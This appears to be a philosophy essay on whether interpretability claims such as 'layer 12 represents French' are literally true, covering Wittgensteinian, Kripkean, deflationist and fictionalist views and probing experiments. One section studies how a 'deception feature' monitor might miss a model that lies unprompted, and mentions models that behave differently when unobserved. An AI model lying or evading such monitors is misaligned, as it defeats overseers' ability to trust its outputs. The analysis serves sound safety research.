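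Bennett and Hacker answer that they never identified pain with its signs, since a person can be in pain without showing it. In their view, investigators must agree on what would count as pain before they investigate whether it is present, because otherwise they couldn't identify what they were looking for. As for parts, they point out that London is part of the United Kingdom even though the United Kingdom belonged to the European Union when they were writing in 2006 and London didn't. Humphries thinks that Searle's charge of behaviourism fails, because Bennett and Hacker treat behaviour as grounds that can mislead. Someone silently reciting the alphabet shows no behaviour.

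Searle is right that rules for using a word don't settle what exists, and Bennett and Hacker don't really dispute this. It is harder for them to explain why the rules should be those of everyday speech. *The Nonsense View* argues that their criticism fails by its own standards, and that neuroscientists who know about it don't endorse it. If meaning is use, it matters that thousands of competent scientists say that neurons "represent" things and understand one another.

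### A technical term with its own criteria

The charge of confusing parts with wholes applies poorly to a layer of a network. Bennett and Hacker themselves say that ascribing psychological properties to a computer is a different mistake, because a computer isn't part of an animal. It also isn't obvious that "represents" applies only to wholes. A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank, but we don't say that the whole car does.

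The objection about maps carries over better. Engineers built the gauge for drivers to read, but nobody designed v, and nobody read it before the researchers did. Later layers respond to it, but like neurons, they know no conventions. The argument about the medium is reversed, because the feature has a medium in the activations and people disagree about whether it has a message.

Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, distinguish an ordinary sense of "represent" from a technical one. In the ordinary sense, Paul represents a gun as having gone off in Peter's hand when he says that it did. Paul can be justified or unjustified in saying so, and what he says is true or false. In the technical sense, a pattern of neurons represents something in the environment because the pattern varies with that thing. Such a pattern can't be false, any more than a footprint can. Trigg and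 Kalish don't object to using the word in the technical sense, as long as nobody draws conclusions from it that only the ordinary sense would support.

Interpretability researchers often require more than this technical sense does. Harding's criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, require that the model use the information and that misrepresentation be possible. A Wittgensteinian can accept "misrepresents" as a further technical term with its own criteria. To say that layer 12 misrepresents the English text about Marseille could mean that the text scores above the cut-off and that later layers then process it as they process French. This use doesn't require faulting the layer for a bad judgement. But the technical sense doesn't permit the step from "layer 12 represents the text as French" to "the model believes that the text is French" or "the model understands French". Those statements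 have other criteria, which a probe result doesn't meet.

Scientists don't use the word "represents" consistently. In 2023, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery published a survey of philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists, which drew about 800 responses according to a contributor to a podcast published by The Transmitter (2025). Respondents were uncertain about which brain activity involves representation, and were more inclined to describe it in causal terms. Interpretability researchers also disagree about how much evidence the word requires. Wittgenstein wouldn't have seen this as a defect, since he thought that many useful words have blurred edges. But because usage varies, describing how "represents" is used gives several answers to whether the example sentence is true.

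### What remains for philosophy

Trigg and Kalish base their account of cognitive science on a distinction between what something consists in and what makes it possible. When a building burns, the burning of the timbers is part of the fire, while oxygen only makes the fire possible. When Paul opens a door, turning the knob is part of his action, while the contraction of a muscle in his forearm only makes the action possible. They think computations in the brain are like the muscle contraction, because Paul couldn't think without them but his thinking doesn't consist in them.

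They argue that cognitive scientists who reject this distinction face a dilemma. If thinking consists in operations that the *brain* performs on representations, then scientists are ascribing Paul's thinking to a part of Paul. If it consists in operations that *Paul* performs on mental representations, Trigg and Kalish think that only Paul could know which representations they were. Such operations would need rules, because some combinations of representations make sense and others don't. But Wittgenstein argued, as part of his *private language argument*, that nobody can follow a rule that only they could ever check, because there would be no difference between following it and merely seeming to.

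According to Trigg and Kalish, cognitive scientists discover what has to happen in and around an intelligent creature for it to think. Philosophers contribute no theory and have the purely therapeutic task of reminding people how they use words such as "think", until the supposed mystery of what thinking is disappears. We would then learn from the discovery of a French feature part of what enables a model to continue a French text, but nothing about what it is to know French.

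This is a sensible warning, but the programme relies on everyday usage being settled. We have long practice in saying which people know French, but much less in describing a machine that converses fluently in French and has never done everyday things, such as shopping, in the language. Competent speakers disagree about how to describe such a machine, and reminders of ordinary usage can't resolve their disagreement. Trigg and Kalish also say that states in the brain count as representations "in virtue of their causal roles", which looks very much like a philosophical theory of representation.

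### Kripke's problem

Saul Kripke found a more radical problem in Wittgenstein in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, retell his example. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, defined as follows:

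x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

Features raise the same problem. Suppose researchers test v on 10,000 texts in twenty languages, and every French text scores high while every other text scores low. None of the texts is in Walloon or Gascon, two Romance languages of the French-speaking world. The results fit the labels "French" and "French or any untested Romance dialect" equally well. If the researchers then test Walloon and get low scores, they have ruled out only Walloon. The rival label for the Marseille sentence came from a text known to activate the feature, whereas these rival labels concern texts that nobody has tested.

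Part of this problem is easier with a network than with a person. Nobody can say for certain how you would have answered every possible sum, but the model's weights determine the score of every possible text, even though there are far too many texts to run. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long. By studying how the model computes the score, researchers may also be able to predict it for languages they haven't tested.

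Yet suppose they had the complete list, and that it gave Gascon texts an average score of 2.2. We still couldn't tell from the list whether the feature represents "French or Gascon", or represents French and responds to Gascon in error. Kripke raised this objection against identifying what we mean with what we are disposed to do. We are disposed to make mistakes, so we can't work out what someone *should* answer from a complete account of what they *would* answer.

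A reply therefore has to name something that separates correct cases from errors. David Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others and make better candidates for meaning. This works well against quus, but less well here, because the borders between Romance dialects are partly a matter of history and politics. Training is a more promising source of a standard. If a high score on a Gascon text leads the model to predict French spellings, and its predictions get worse as a result, the model has done badly by the standard that training applied. That standard doesn't depend on what researchers call the feature. But it applies to the model's predictions, to which thousands of other directions also contribute, so a bad prediction doesn't by itself show that the error was in v.

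Kripke's reply on Wittgenstein's behalf gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what they mean. We count people as meaning addition if their answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct them when they don't. Hacker and many other scholars reject this as a reading of Wittgenstein, who wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that we show it in what we do. Both readings appeal to a practice in which people take part. Since layer 12 takes part in no practice, any that makes "French" the right label and Gascon an error would seem to belong to the researchers. This comes close to the view that content is a gloss researchers add to a mechanism.

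Barman and colleagues apply the problem to whole models rather than to features. They compare a model's training data to your past sums, so success on any finite test doesn't show that the model has learned the rule. They add that an ongoing practice holds human speakers to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". As evidence, they report that models trained to add numbers up to a certain length were almost always right within that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six remedies from the literature often extended the range but didn't remove the collapse. They propose testing two abilities separately: abstraction, which means replacing the particular numbers in a problem with variables and applying the resulting formula to new numbers, and recursion, which means applying one procedure repeatedly.

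These tests are useful, but they have less to do with Kripke's argument than it appears. His sceptic can raise the same doubt about someone who has never made a mistake in arithmetic, so the argument doesn't predict the collapse and isn't supported by it. The collapse is ordinary evidence that those models hadn't learned to add in general. Tests of abstraction and recursion are also finite, so a sceptic could construct a quus-like alternative that fits the results of each one. For features, the practical lesson is to test the label on dialects and mixed texts well outside the original sample, which improves our predictions but doesn't answer Kripke.

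### Inferentialist readings of language models

Robert Brandom has developed the idea of meaning as use into a detailed theory called *inferentialism*, which explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inferences. Understanding "this text is French" means knowing, among other things, that it follows from "this text is by Flaubert, in the original" and rules out "this text is in English". For Brandom these connections are norms. People who assert something commit themselves to its consequences, and others may ask them for reasons.

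In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) think that inferentialism suits language models better than the view that language mirrors the world. They point out that a model learns from text and from human ratings of its answers. An inferentialist can call its sentences meaningful without first establishing that it has intentions or a mind. They also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, in which the ratings supply some of the norms. They acknowledge a tension between Brandom's norms and the numerical processing inside a model.

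Their "anti-representationalism" is a thesis about how language gets its meaning, and it doesn't imply that layer 12 lacks a French feature. They themselves describe the transformer design as letting a model represent syntactic structures and concepts. Someone can consistently hold both that the word "French" gets its meaning from its role in inference and that a direction in layer 12 tracks which texts are French.

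It is less clear whether inferentialists can assign content to the feature itself. The feature's role is causal, in that French words raise the score and a high score makes further French words more likely. A high score doesn't commit the layer to anything, and nobody can ask the layer for its reasons.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) extends this point to entire models. When a person and a model exchange messages, only the person assesses them as correct or justified and bears responsibility for relying on them. In some experiments, researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and the model sometimes reports it. Fenoglio holds that even a reliable report would not be a commitment, because making a commitment requires a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. Fenoglio says that no behavioural evidence can show that a model has such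 a position, but leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems one.

If that is right, researchers who say that layer 12 got the Marseille text wrong are applying their own standard of correctness. But Fenoglio's conclusion depends on tying meaning to social standing from the start. A realist who ties content to information and use can accept everything Fenoglio says about responsibility and still say that the state in layer 12 represents French.

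### When researchers can read and change the state

Researchers can now read some properties off a network's activations and change its output by altering them, in some cases very reliably. This refutes remark 608 in *Zettel* if we read it literally and apply it to networks, which Wittgenstein never did, because for these properties order does continue towards the centre. Researchers also don't need to know the network's history, as they would with the imaginary seed, because the weights are enough. The modest reading, that nothing *had* to be there, is still tenable, but it gives researchers no reason to doubt what they have found.

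Wittgenstein's arguments about privacy don't apply either. In the *Investigations*, he imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, so the contents can play no part in what "beetle" means. With a neural network, anybody who has the weights can look inside and agree on what is there. They can also move (3, 1) from one run of the model to another and see what happens. So the half of Trigg and Kalish's dilemma that rests on privacy doesn't count against the example sentence.

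Bennett and Hacker's point about maps still holds, but it doesn't rule out a technical use of "represents". They could insist that later layers merely react to the score and don't read it. But training has adjusted these reactions to what earlier layers produce, and this adjustment partly fills the role of a convention, though nobody agreed to it. If researchers say that layer 12 represents French in a technical sense, and explain that sense, Bennett and Hacker have no reason to object, because they themselves say that scientists may introduce new concepts.

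They do hold that we must settle what a word means before we investigate whether it applies, and Humphries regards this as the most vulnerable part of their position. If, as Quine thought, scientific results and the meanings of scientific words develop together, then reliable interventions could give researchers good reason to change what they count as representing something. Wittgenstein was less strict on this point than his defenders. In *On Certainty*, his last notes, he compares the propositions we treat as fixed to the bed of a river and the rest to the water. He distinguishes the movement of the water from a shift of the bed, but says there is no sharp division between them.

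## Deflationism and fictionalism about content

Kripke's problem suggests that "French" is the right label for a feature because of something about the researchers rather than something about layer 12. The philosopher Frances Egan reaches a similar conclusion from the way cognitive scientists build their theories. Hers is the best-known deflationist account. Fictionalists go further and deny that such labels are ever literally true.

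### Egan's theory and its gloss

Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, summarises her 2025 book in three claims:

1. Calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
2. Content isn't essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always have practical reasons for attributing content. They use it to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

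In the Brains Blog *Symposium* on the book, she adds that all sorts of relations, some of them causal, may hold between a brain state and Paris, and that some may be our reason for saying the state represents Paris. She denies only that interpreting the state as representing Paris reveals a further relation.

Egan's simplest example is a physical system that adds. A scientist maps states of the system, such as groups of neurons firing, onto numbers. Under a good mapping, whenever the system is in the states for two numbers, it moves into the state for their sum. The mapping compactly describes which states cause which. The states represent numbers in the sense that the mapping exists, and Egan sees little point in asking whether they really represent them. She calls the numbers assigned to the states their *mathematical content*.

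A full theory also describes the algorithm and the structures that carry it out. It includes an *ecological component*, made up of facts about the system's normal environment, such as which outside conditions reliably go with which inner states. These facts explain why computing that function is enough for success there. In David Marr's theory of vision, for instance, an early mechanism takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes. This helps an animal find edges because, in its normal surroundings, intensity tends to change sharply at the edges of objects.

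Egan calls all of this the "theory proper". When a scientist adds that the mechanism represents edges, this is a *gloss*, by which she means an informal description that suits the scientist's purposes. The toy model's French feature divides up as follows:

| Part of the account | In the toy model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Function computed | The score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second | Theory |
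| Algorithm and structures | Earlier layers raise the score in response to certain tokens, and later layers respond to a high score by making French tokens more probable | Theory |
| Normal environment | In the training data, scores above 1.4 nearly always went with French text | Theory |
| Content | The state represents French text | Gloss |
| Accuracy | The score of 1.9 for the English sentence about Marseille was a mistake | Gloss |

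The mathematical part is easier to accept for a network than for a brain, because engineers chose a format in which patterns of charge in a chip stand for numbers, while nobody designed neurons to do so.

The last row of the table gives one of the main reasons for having a gloss. We usually describe the abilities we want to explain in terms of success and error, as when we say that an animal knows where an object is or that a model can tell French from English. The theory describes only causes and effects, so scientists need something to connect it with the ability they started from. Egan thinks content makes this connection by letting them sort the system's runs into accurate and mistaken ones. In her view, a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss.

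### The frog and the fly

Egan's main reason for keeping content out of the theory is that the facts don't single out one content. A state in a frog's visual system makes the frog snap at prey. Egan (2020) points out in *Content is pragmatic* that in the frog's normal surroundings this state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. The choice among these contents affects what counts as an error. When the frog snaps at a black pellet flicked past it, the state is wrong if it represents flies or food, but right if it represents small dark moving things.

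In a comment under her precis, Egan explains how a scientist might choose what content to attribute to a frog's internal state. A scientist studying the frog's role in its habitat might say "fly", one explaining how the state helps the frog survive might say "food", and one working out how the prey-catching mechanism operates might say "small dark moving thing".

Nicholas Shea has tried to determine what the frog's state represents without appealing to anybody's interests. He begins with a task that the system performs, such as getting nutrients, and asks which correlation directly explains its performance. The state's correlation with nutritious flying objects does so, while its correlation with small dark moving things explains the performance only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. Shea concludes that the state represents nutritious flying objects. Egan grants that all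 these correlations are objective, but says that there are too many of them and that the frog exploits them all equally. Shea's preferred explanation is simpler to state once we have described the task as getting nutrients, but Egan thinks the preference for simple explanations is ours and not the frog's.

Layer 12 has a similar set of candidates. High scores occur on texts that contain words such as *dans* and *est*, on French texts, and on texts about to continue in French. These usually coincide, but a French letter that is about to quote a page of English is a French text that won't continue in French. A researcher tracing how earlier layers produce the score might say that the state represents certain words. Somebody building a monitor would say "French text", and somebody explaining how the state improves the model's predictions might prefer "text that will continue in French".

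The label "French or associated with France" is a different sort of rival, because it and "French" classify some of the training texts differently. Of the 1,000 high-scoring training texts imagined earlier, ten were English texts about France. Making French words more probable improved the model's predictions on the French texts and presumably worsened them on those ten. Training therefore strengthened this response because of the French texts and despite the English ones. This is a fact about the model's history, whichever kind of explanation we prefer. Egan can include it in the theory and still say that calling the ten cases "errors" belongs to the gloss, but this fact leaves the researcher with fewer reasonable choices than the frog example suggests.

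Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument from the frog unpersuasive for a more general reason. If we can't say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Some attributions fit the mechanism and its surroundings better than others. This seems right, since a mountain exists even though nobody can say exactly where it ends. A realist could hold that layer 12 represents something close to French text, with a vague boundary. The example sentence would then commit its speaker to less than it seems to, and there might be no fact about whether the Marseille sentence was a mistake.

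Orlandi also thinks Egan's second claim begs the question. Suppose the auditory system computes the same mathematical function as Marr's visual mechanism. Egan would say their states are of the same kind but have different contents. But an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Orlandi considers it an open question whether the visual and auditory states are of the same kind.

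### Can the vehicle be real if the content is not?

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, describes her view as realism about vehicles combined with pragmatism about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that the two don't fit together. The brain is full of signals, and nothing marks some of them as vehicles. Experimenters look for activity that correlates with something, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally take the activity to represent it. They then keep revising both the content and the vehicle, perhaps moving from the firing rate of a single cell to the timing of its spikes or to a pattern across a population. If scientists can find vehicles only by assigning contents, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to leave content out of the theory. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles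 and content or realism about both.

Interpretability researchers went through a similar process when they moved from single neurons to directions. The direction a probe finds depends on its training labels, so a probe trained to detect Romance languages would probably find a somewhat different direction from v.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that scientists have to look for activity that correlates with some variable, but denies that the variable is the content. The correlation is an objective fact and belongs in the theory. She and the realists disagree about whether such facts determine the content on their own or only together with scientists' goals. A provisional label may help scientists discover a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the label is part of the finished theory. She adds that scientists want their theories to hold even in environments where the original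 label wouldn't apply.

Evidence from neural networks partly supports Egan's view that the vehicle doesn't depend on our interests. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, and an intervention has the same effect whatever researchers call the direction. But Mace and Roskies could point out that directions very close to v pass the same tests, so something has to select v as *the* vehicle, and often it is a probe trained on our labels. Egan's best answer is probably that the vehicle is a narrow range of directions with nearly the same causes and effects. This makes the vehicle less precise but keeps it independent of our interests.

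A commenter on the precis raises the related objection that a scientist must already have some idea of what the system is doing to decide which correlations matter. Even the phrase "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation, since we could describe the same events purely as chemistry. The commenter concludes that practical interests affect every part of the theory, so the theory can't be separated from the gloss. Egan replies that scientists do use representational terms to describe the ability they want to explain, but that their eventual explanation needn't use them.

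This complaint is weaker against networks than against frogs. The fact to be explained may be that the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in French texts, and we can state that fact without saying that the model recognises anything. Researchers study French because it interests them, but their interest doesn't affect how well the model predicts French text.

### Does content explain anything?

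Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's standards and argues that content sometimes meets them. On Heemskerk's reconstruction, content belongs in the theory only if it is *essential*, meaning that scientists use it to tell one kind of state from another, and *naturalistic*, meaning that a relation in nature determines it independently of the scientists' purposes. Egan thinks content fails both conditions. In her view, scientists tell states apart by the mathematical function those states compute, which can stay the same while the content changes, and scientists' purposes help determine the content, as in the frog example.

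Heemskerk notes that the function can change too. If part of the cortex starts to receive different inputs, it may adapt and compute something else. So Egan's argument needs more than the claim that content can change. Heemskerk takes Egan's real test to be whether changing the content would change what the system does or how it does it. The proposed example of content that passes this test comes from a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. Heemskerk argues that what the system can tell apart and what it can decode from its own states limit the contents scientists may assign in this case, regardless of what they find convenient.

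We can apply the same idea to layer 12. Suppose it gives Gascon and French texts the same scores, and later layers treat the two alike. The network's own abilities then give us no grounds for saying that the state represents French rather than Gascon. Now suppose further training teaches the model to separate them, so that Gascon texts score near zero and no longer get French continuations. The content has narrowed from "French or Gascon" to "French", and the system now behaves differently.

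This answer is principled, but it rules out a kind of error. If a content can never be finer than the distinctions the network makes, then before the extra training the state could not have represented French and misrepresented Gascon. The possibility of such errors was a large part of the reason for talking about content. Egan could add that her theory already includes everything that happened in the example, namely the changes in the scores and in their effects on later layers. It is hard to say what else we explain by mentioning that the content changed too.

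Shea has suggested that this last disagreement is only about a label. He thinks that anyone who accepts the relevant facts about correlations, tasks and inner processing, and agrees that they explain behaviour, has accepted everything a realist needs. Egan denies that the dispute is verbal, because the same facts explain success and failure without mentioning content. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if representation talk is just convenient labelling, the main motive for positing representations is gone, and we should conclude that some forms of cognition have no content.

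Egan says in her book that the notions of representation and content will eventually drop out of a naturalistic explanation of our abilities. Chirimuuta replies, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, that explanations of this kind admit only causal relations from the start, so scientists haven't *discovered* that nothing else exists. Egan answers, in *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, that we don't have to choose between the scientific picture of ourselves and the ordinary one. Chirimuuta's point is important for neural networks too. A complete list of a model's weights and activations would not include any contents even if the model had them, so their absence is not evidence that the model represents nothing.

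### Fictionalism

Deflationists and fictionalists both deny that layer 12 stands in a special relation to French, but they disagree about whether the example sentence is true. Egan says that "this structure represents an edge" is shorthand for facts about how the structure correlates with things like the boundaries of objects. If the sentence about French is the same kind of shorthand, it is true whenever the correlations hold. A fictionalist thinks the sentence means what realists take it to mean, and is therefore not true.

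A deflationist can avoid calling attributions of content fictions by comparing them to measurements. As Orlandi explains, Egan compares describing somebody's beliefs to giving a temperature. When we say that an object is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out one of its physical properties, and the statement is true even though the property isn't itself a number. Orlandi doubts that the comparison goes far enough. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary in a way that the choice between "believes it is raining" and "believes it is sunny" is not, and a realist will want to know why a particular description picks out the right cause.

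Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, explains that fictionalism is attractive because it would let scientists keep using the language of representation, which would be a loss to give up, without having to solve the hard problem of how a physical state comes to have content. But Sprevak raises two serious objections: fictionalists still face the hard problem, and fictional representations can't provide the explanations that cognitive science requires of them.

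The hard problem might return. In the story researchers tell about layer 12, the state represents French and not cookery. Something has to make this version correct, and a rule that picked out the correct version for every state would look very much like a theory of content.

The objection about explanation depends on *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing in whatever appears in the best explanation of the evidence. If the best explanation of a model's French answer is that layer 12 represented the prompt as French, we seem to have a reason to believe that it did. Fictionalists who accept the same inference elsewhere in cognitive science need a reason to reject it here.

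One fictionalist reply concerns *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and adjusts when the input differs. The fictionalist first removes as much representational language as possible. A "prediction" becomes a signal from one level of the brain down to the next, an "error" becomes a signal back up, and a "prior belief" becomes a bias towards certain patterns of activity. The fictionalist treats any representational language that remains as make-believe, in the philosopher Kendall Walton's sense. In one of Walton's examples, children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. If there is a stump behind a bush, then in the game there is a bear behind the bush, even if no child has noticed. The bears are imaginary, but the children can use them to keep track of real stumps. On this view, neuroscientists likewise use imaginary representations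 to keep track of real neural events that would be too complicated to follow one by one.

The fictionalist then offers a rival explanation, that perhaps the theory works because the brain resembles a representing machine in certain respects, without representing anything. The fictionalist argues that this accounts for the theory's success just as well, without having to explain where content comes from, and so inference to the best explanation, properly applied, favours the fictionalist's account.

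The weak point is the phrase "in certain respects". Layer 12 resembles something that represents French in that its states vary with the language of the text and later layers act on them. If those resemblances are all the explanation needs, the fictionalist's view is Egan's theory with a different description of the gloss. If the resemblance must also include having states that are correct for some texts and incorrect for others, it is unclear what more layer 12 would need to actually represent French.

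Fictionalism is easier to defend for networks than for people. Pretending seems to require a mind whose states have content, so critics have charged that fictionalism about human minds undermines itself. Researchers can pretend that a network represents French without doubting that their own thoughts have content.

### Where the observable ends

Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), is more cautious than fictionalism because it takes no position on whether representations exist, while fictionalism denies that they do. Van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. We can accept and use such a theory without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. Unlike Ayer, van Fraassen thinks that claims about unobservable things are meaningful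 and are either true or false.

Joshi and colleagues apply constructive empiricism to sparse autoencoders. A researcher who takes this view can use an autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts. They find this liberating, since nobody has to settle what concepts are, but they think it also obliges researchers to be honest about what their tools deliver.

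To apply the view to the example sentence, we need to know what counts as observable. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could perceive it without instruments from the right place. Jupiter's moons qualify because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but a particle in a cloud chamber doesn't, because we see only the trail it leaves. By this standard the activations are unobservable, since nobody can see the charges in a chip. That seems too strict, because the theory is about the numbers, and anyone with the weights, the text and enough time could work them out on paper.

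Suppose, then, that any activation a researcher can record is observable. Accepting the example sentence as empirically adequate is still a large commitment, because an empirically adequate theory must be right about everything observable, not just what people have observed so far. For the example sentence, this includes the scores of all the texts nobody has run through the model, and arguably the results of all the interventions nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two directions might have identical scores on every recorded text but respond differently when a researcher changes them.

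Agnosticism about content differs from agnosticism about electrons, which are too small to see. Once researchers have recorded every activation in layer 12 and the result of every intervention, there is no smaller part left to observe that could contain the content. If content is unobservable, it is because only a theory connects a state with what it represents, as Drayson says of brains.

A constructive empiricist who draws the line here believes everything in the theory rows of the table above and suspends judgement about the gloss. In practice this differs little from deflationism. The constructive empiricist allows that layer 12 may represent French in some further sense we can't detect, while Egan thinks that once we know the correlations and the researchers' purposes, there is nothing more to find out.

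### Features as tools

Interpretability researchers have begun to face the same choice. Joshi and colleagues distinguish *ontological faithfulness* from *instrumental adequacy*, using the example of a "deception feature". The researchers who found it may have discovered something that the model really represents, or they may have made up a useful fiction for predicting and steering the model. For Joshi and colleagues, faithfulness would require the feature to correspond to a real unit of the model's computation.

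A probe can read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, off the activations of BERT, an older language model, with over 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that similar probes could also learn labels assigned to words at random. Elazar and colleagues then removed the information the part-of-speech probes relied on, and BERT predicted words almost as well as before. These findings challenge the common view that the probe's accuracy shows that BERT represents parts of speech.

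The BERT results distinguish information that a model contains from information that it uses, a difference researchers can test for. Such tests don't settle the dispute between Egan and the realists. If removing the information had ruined BERT's predictions, the state that carried it would have been a real part of the computation, but Egan would still have called the label "noun" a gloss. A deflationist can therefore insist on ontological faithfulness, as long as it only means that the vehicle is real.

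Some researchers now put usefulness first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to *pragmatic interpretability*. The team picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which can be tested today and stand in for the eventual goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and inventing new ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being evaluated, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

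Judging methods by their results is a decision about how to do research, and it doesn't imply that features are fictions. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, describes the hope as picking up "90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time". Taken at face value, that is a claim about concepts the model really uses. A team that judges its methods this way can be realist, deflationist or fictionalist about content.

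Joshi and colleagues object that nobody can be wholly pragmatic. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that persists outside the task, so the test has to rule out other explanations of that success under which the method would fail at the real goal. They note that probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the data changed, and they blame training data that didn't determine which features should carry over to new cases.

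Suppose that a company tests the deception feature on 1,000 answers, half of them lies. It flags 480 of the lies and only 10 of the honest answers, so it is right 97% of the time. But suppose the researchers got all the lies by asking the model to play a dishonest character. The feature may then respond to deception or to playing a part. Both hypotheses fit the results equally well, but they make opposite predictions about a model that lies without being asked to. A user who knows only that the tool has worked so far has no reason to expect it to catch such a model.

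The user can get a reason without becoming a realist about content. It would help to know what raises the score, what later layers do with it, and whether both stay the same when no character is involved. These questions are about the vehicle and its correlations, which Egan includes in the theory. The word "deception" is also useful because it suggests cases to test, such as misleading omissions or lies in French. Someone who stops using the word may forget to test these cases, but a deflationist has no reason to stop using it.

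In one respect, this case is harder for a deflationist than the French feature, because whether a text is French doesn't depend on anything inside the model. To deceive, in the ordinary sense, is to say one thing while representing the facts as otherwise, so applying the label "deception" already attributes content to the model's states. If that content is a gloss, then whether a false answer was a lie or an honest mistake depends partly on the purposes of the people asking. A deflationist can reply that the company mainly needs to know whether the model gives false answers even when its activations carry the correct one, and whether it does so more often when nobody seems to be checking. The company can investigate these causal questions without first deciding what the model represents.

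## What experiments on networks show

"Layer 12 represents French text" claims more than "a probe can read French off layer 12", because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what evidence would support the stronger claim. Harding turns each of the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopted into a test:

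1. The activations carry *information* about a property if a probe trained on some inputs predicts the property well on others.
2. The model *uses* the information if its output gets worse when an intervention makes the property harder to read and leaves everything else as readable as before.
3. An activation *misrepresents* the property if the output improves when an intervention moves the reading towards the truth, again without changing anything else.

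The second and third tests also need probes, because we don't know how the later layers decode the activations. We can list every multiplication those layers perform, but we can't tell from the list which activations they treat as a sign of French. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and asks for interventions that change the reading of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for them. Nobody can check every such probe, or every other property the intervention might disturb, so real experiments only approximate the tests.

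### Information

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to do the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes do this. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags too. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word.

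| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe is only slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it is far more accurate on the random ones, which a probe can only memorise. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is better evidence, though that probe also memorised a great deal.

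*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe does best on the control purely by memorising, so the two tasks aren't really alike. Researchers still use the method in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting where a state came from. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

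Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with two other figures. The floor is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the whole input could predict. What counts is how much of the gap the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a change in the data lowered the probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but this did not show that the model's representation had deteriorated. The ceiling had also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Garg also rechecked four influential claims that language models represent geography, positions in the board game Othello, truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up, but the input text alone largely explained the results behind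 others.

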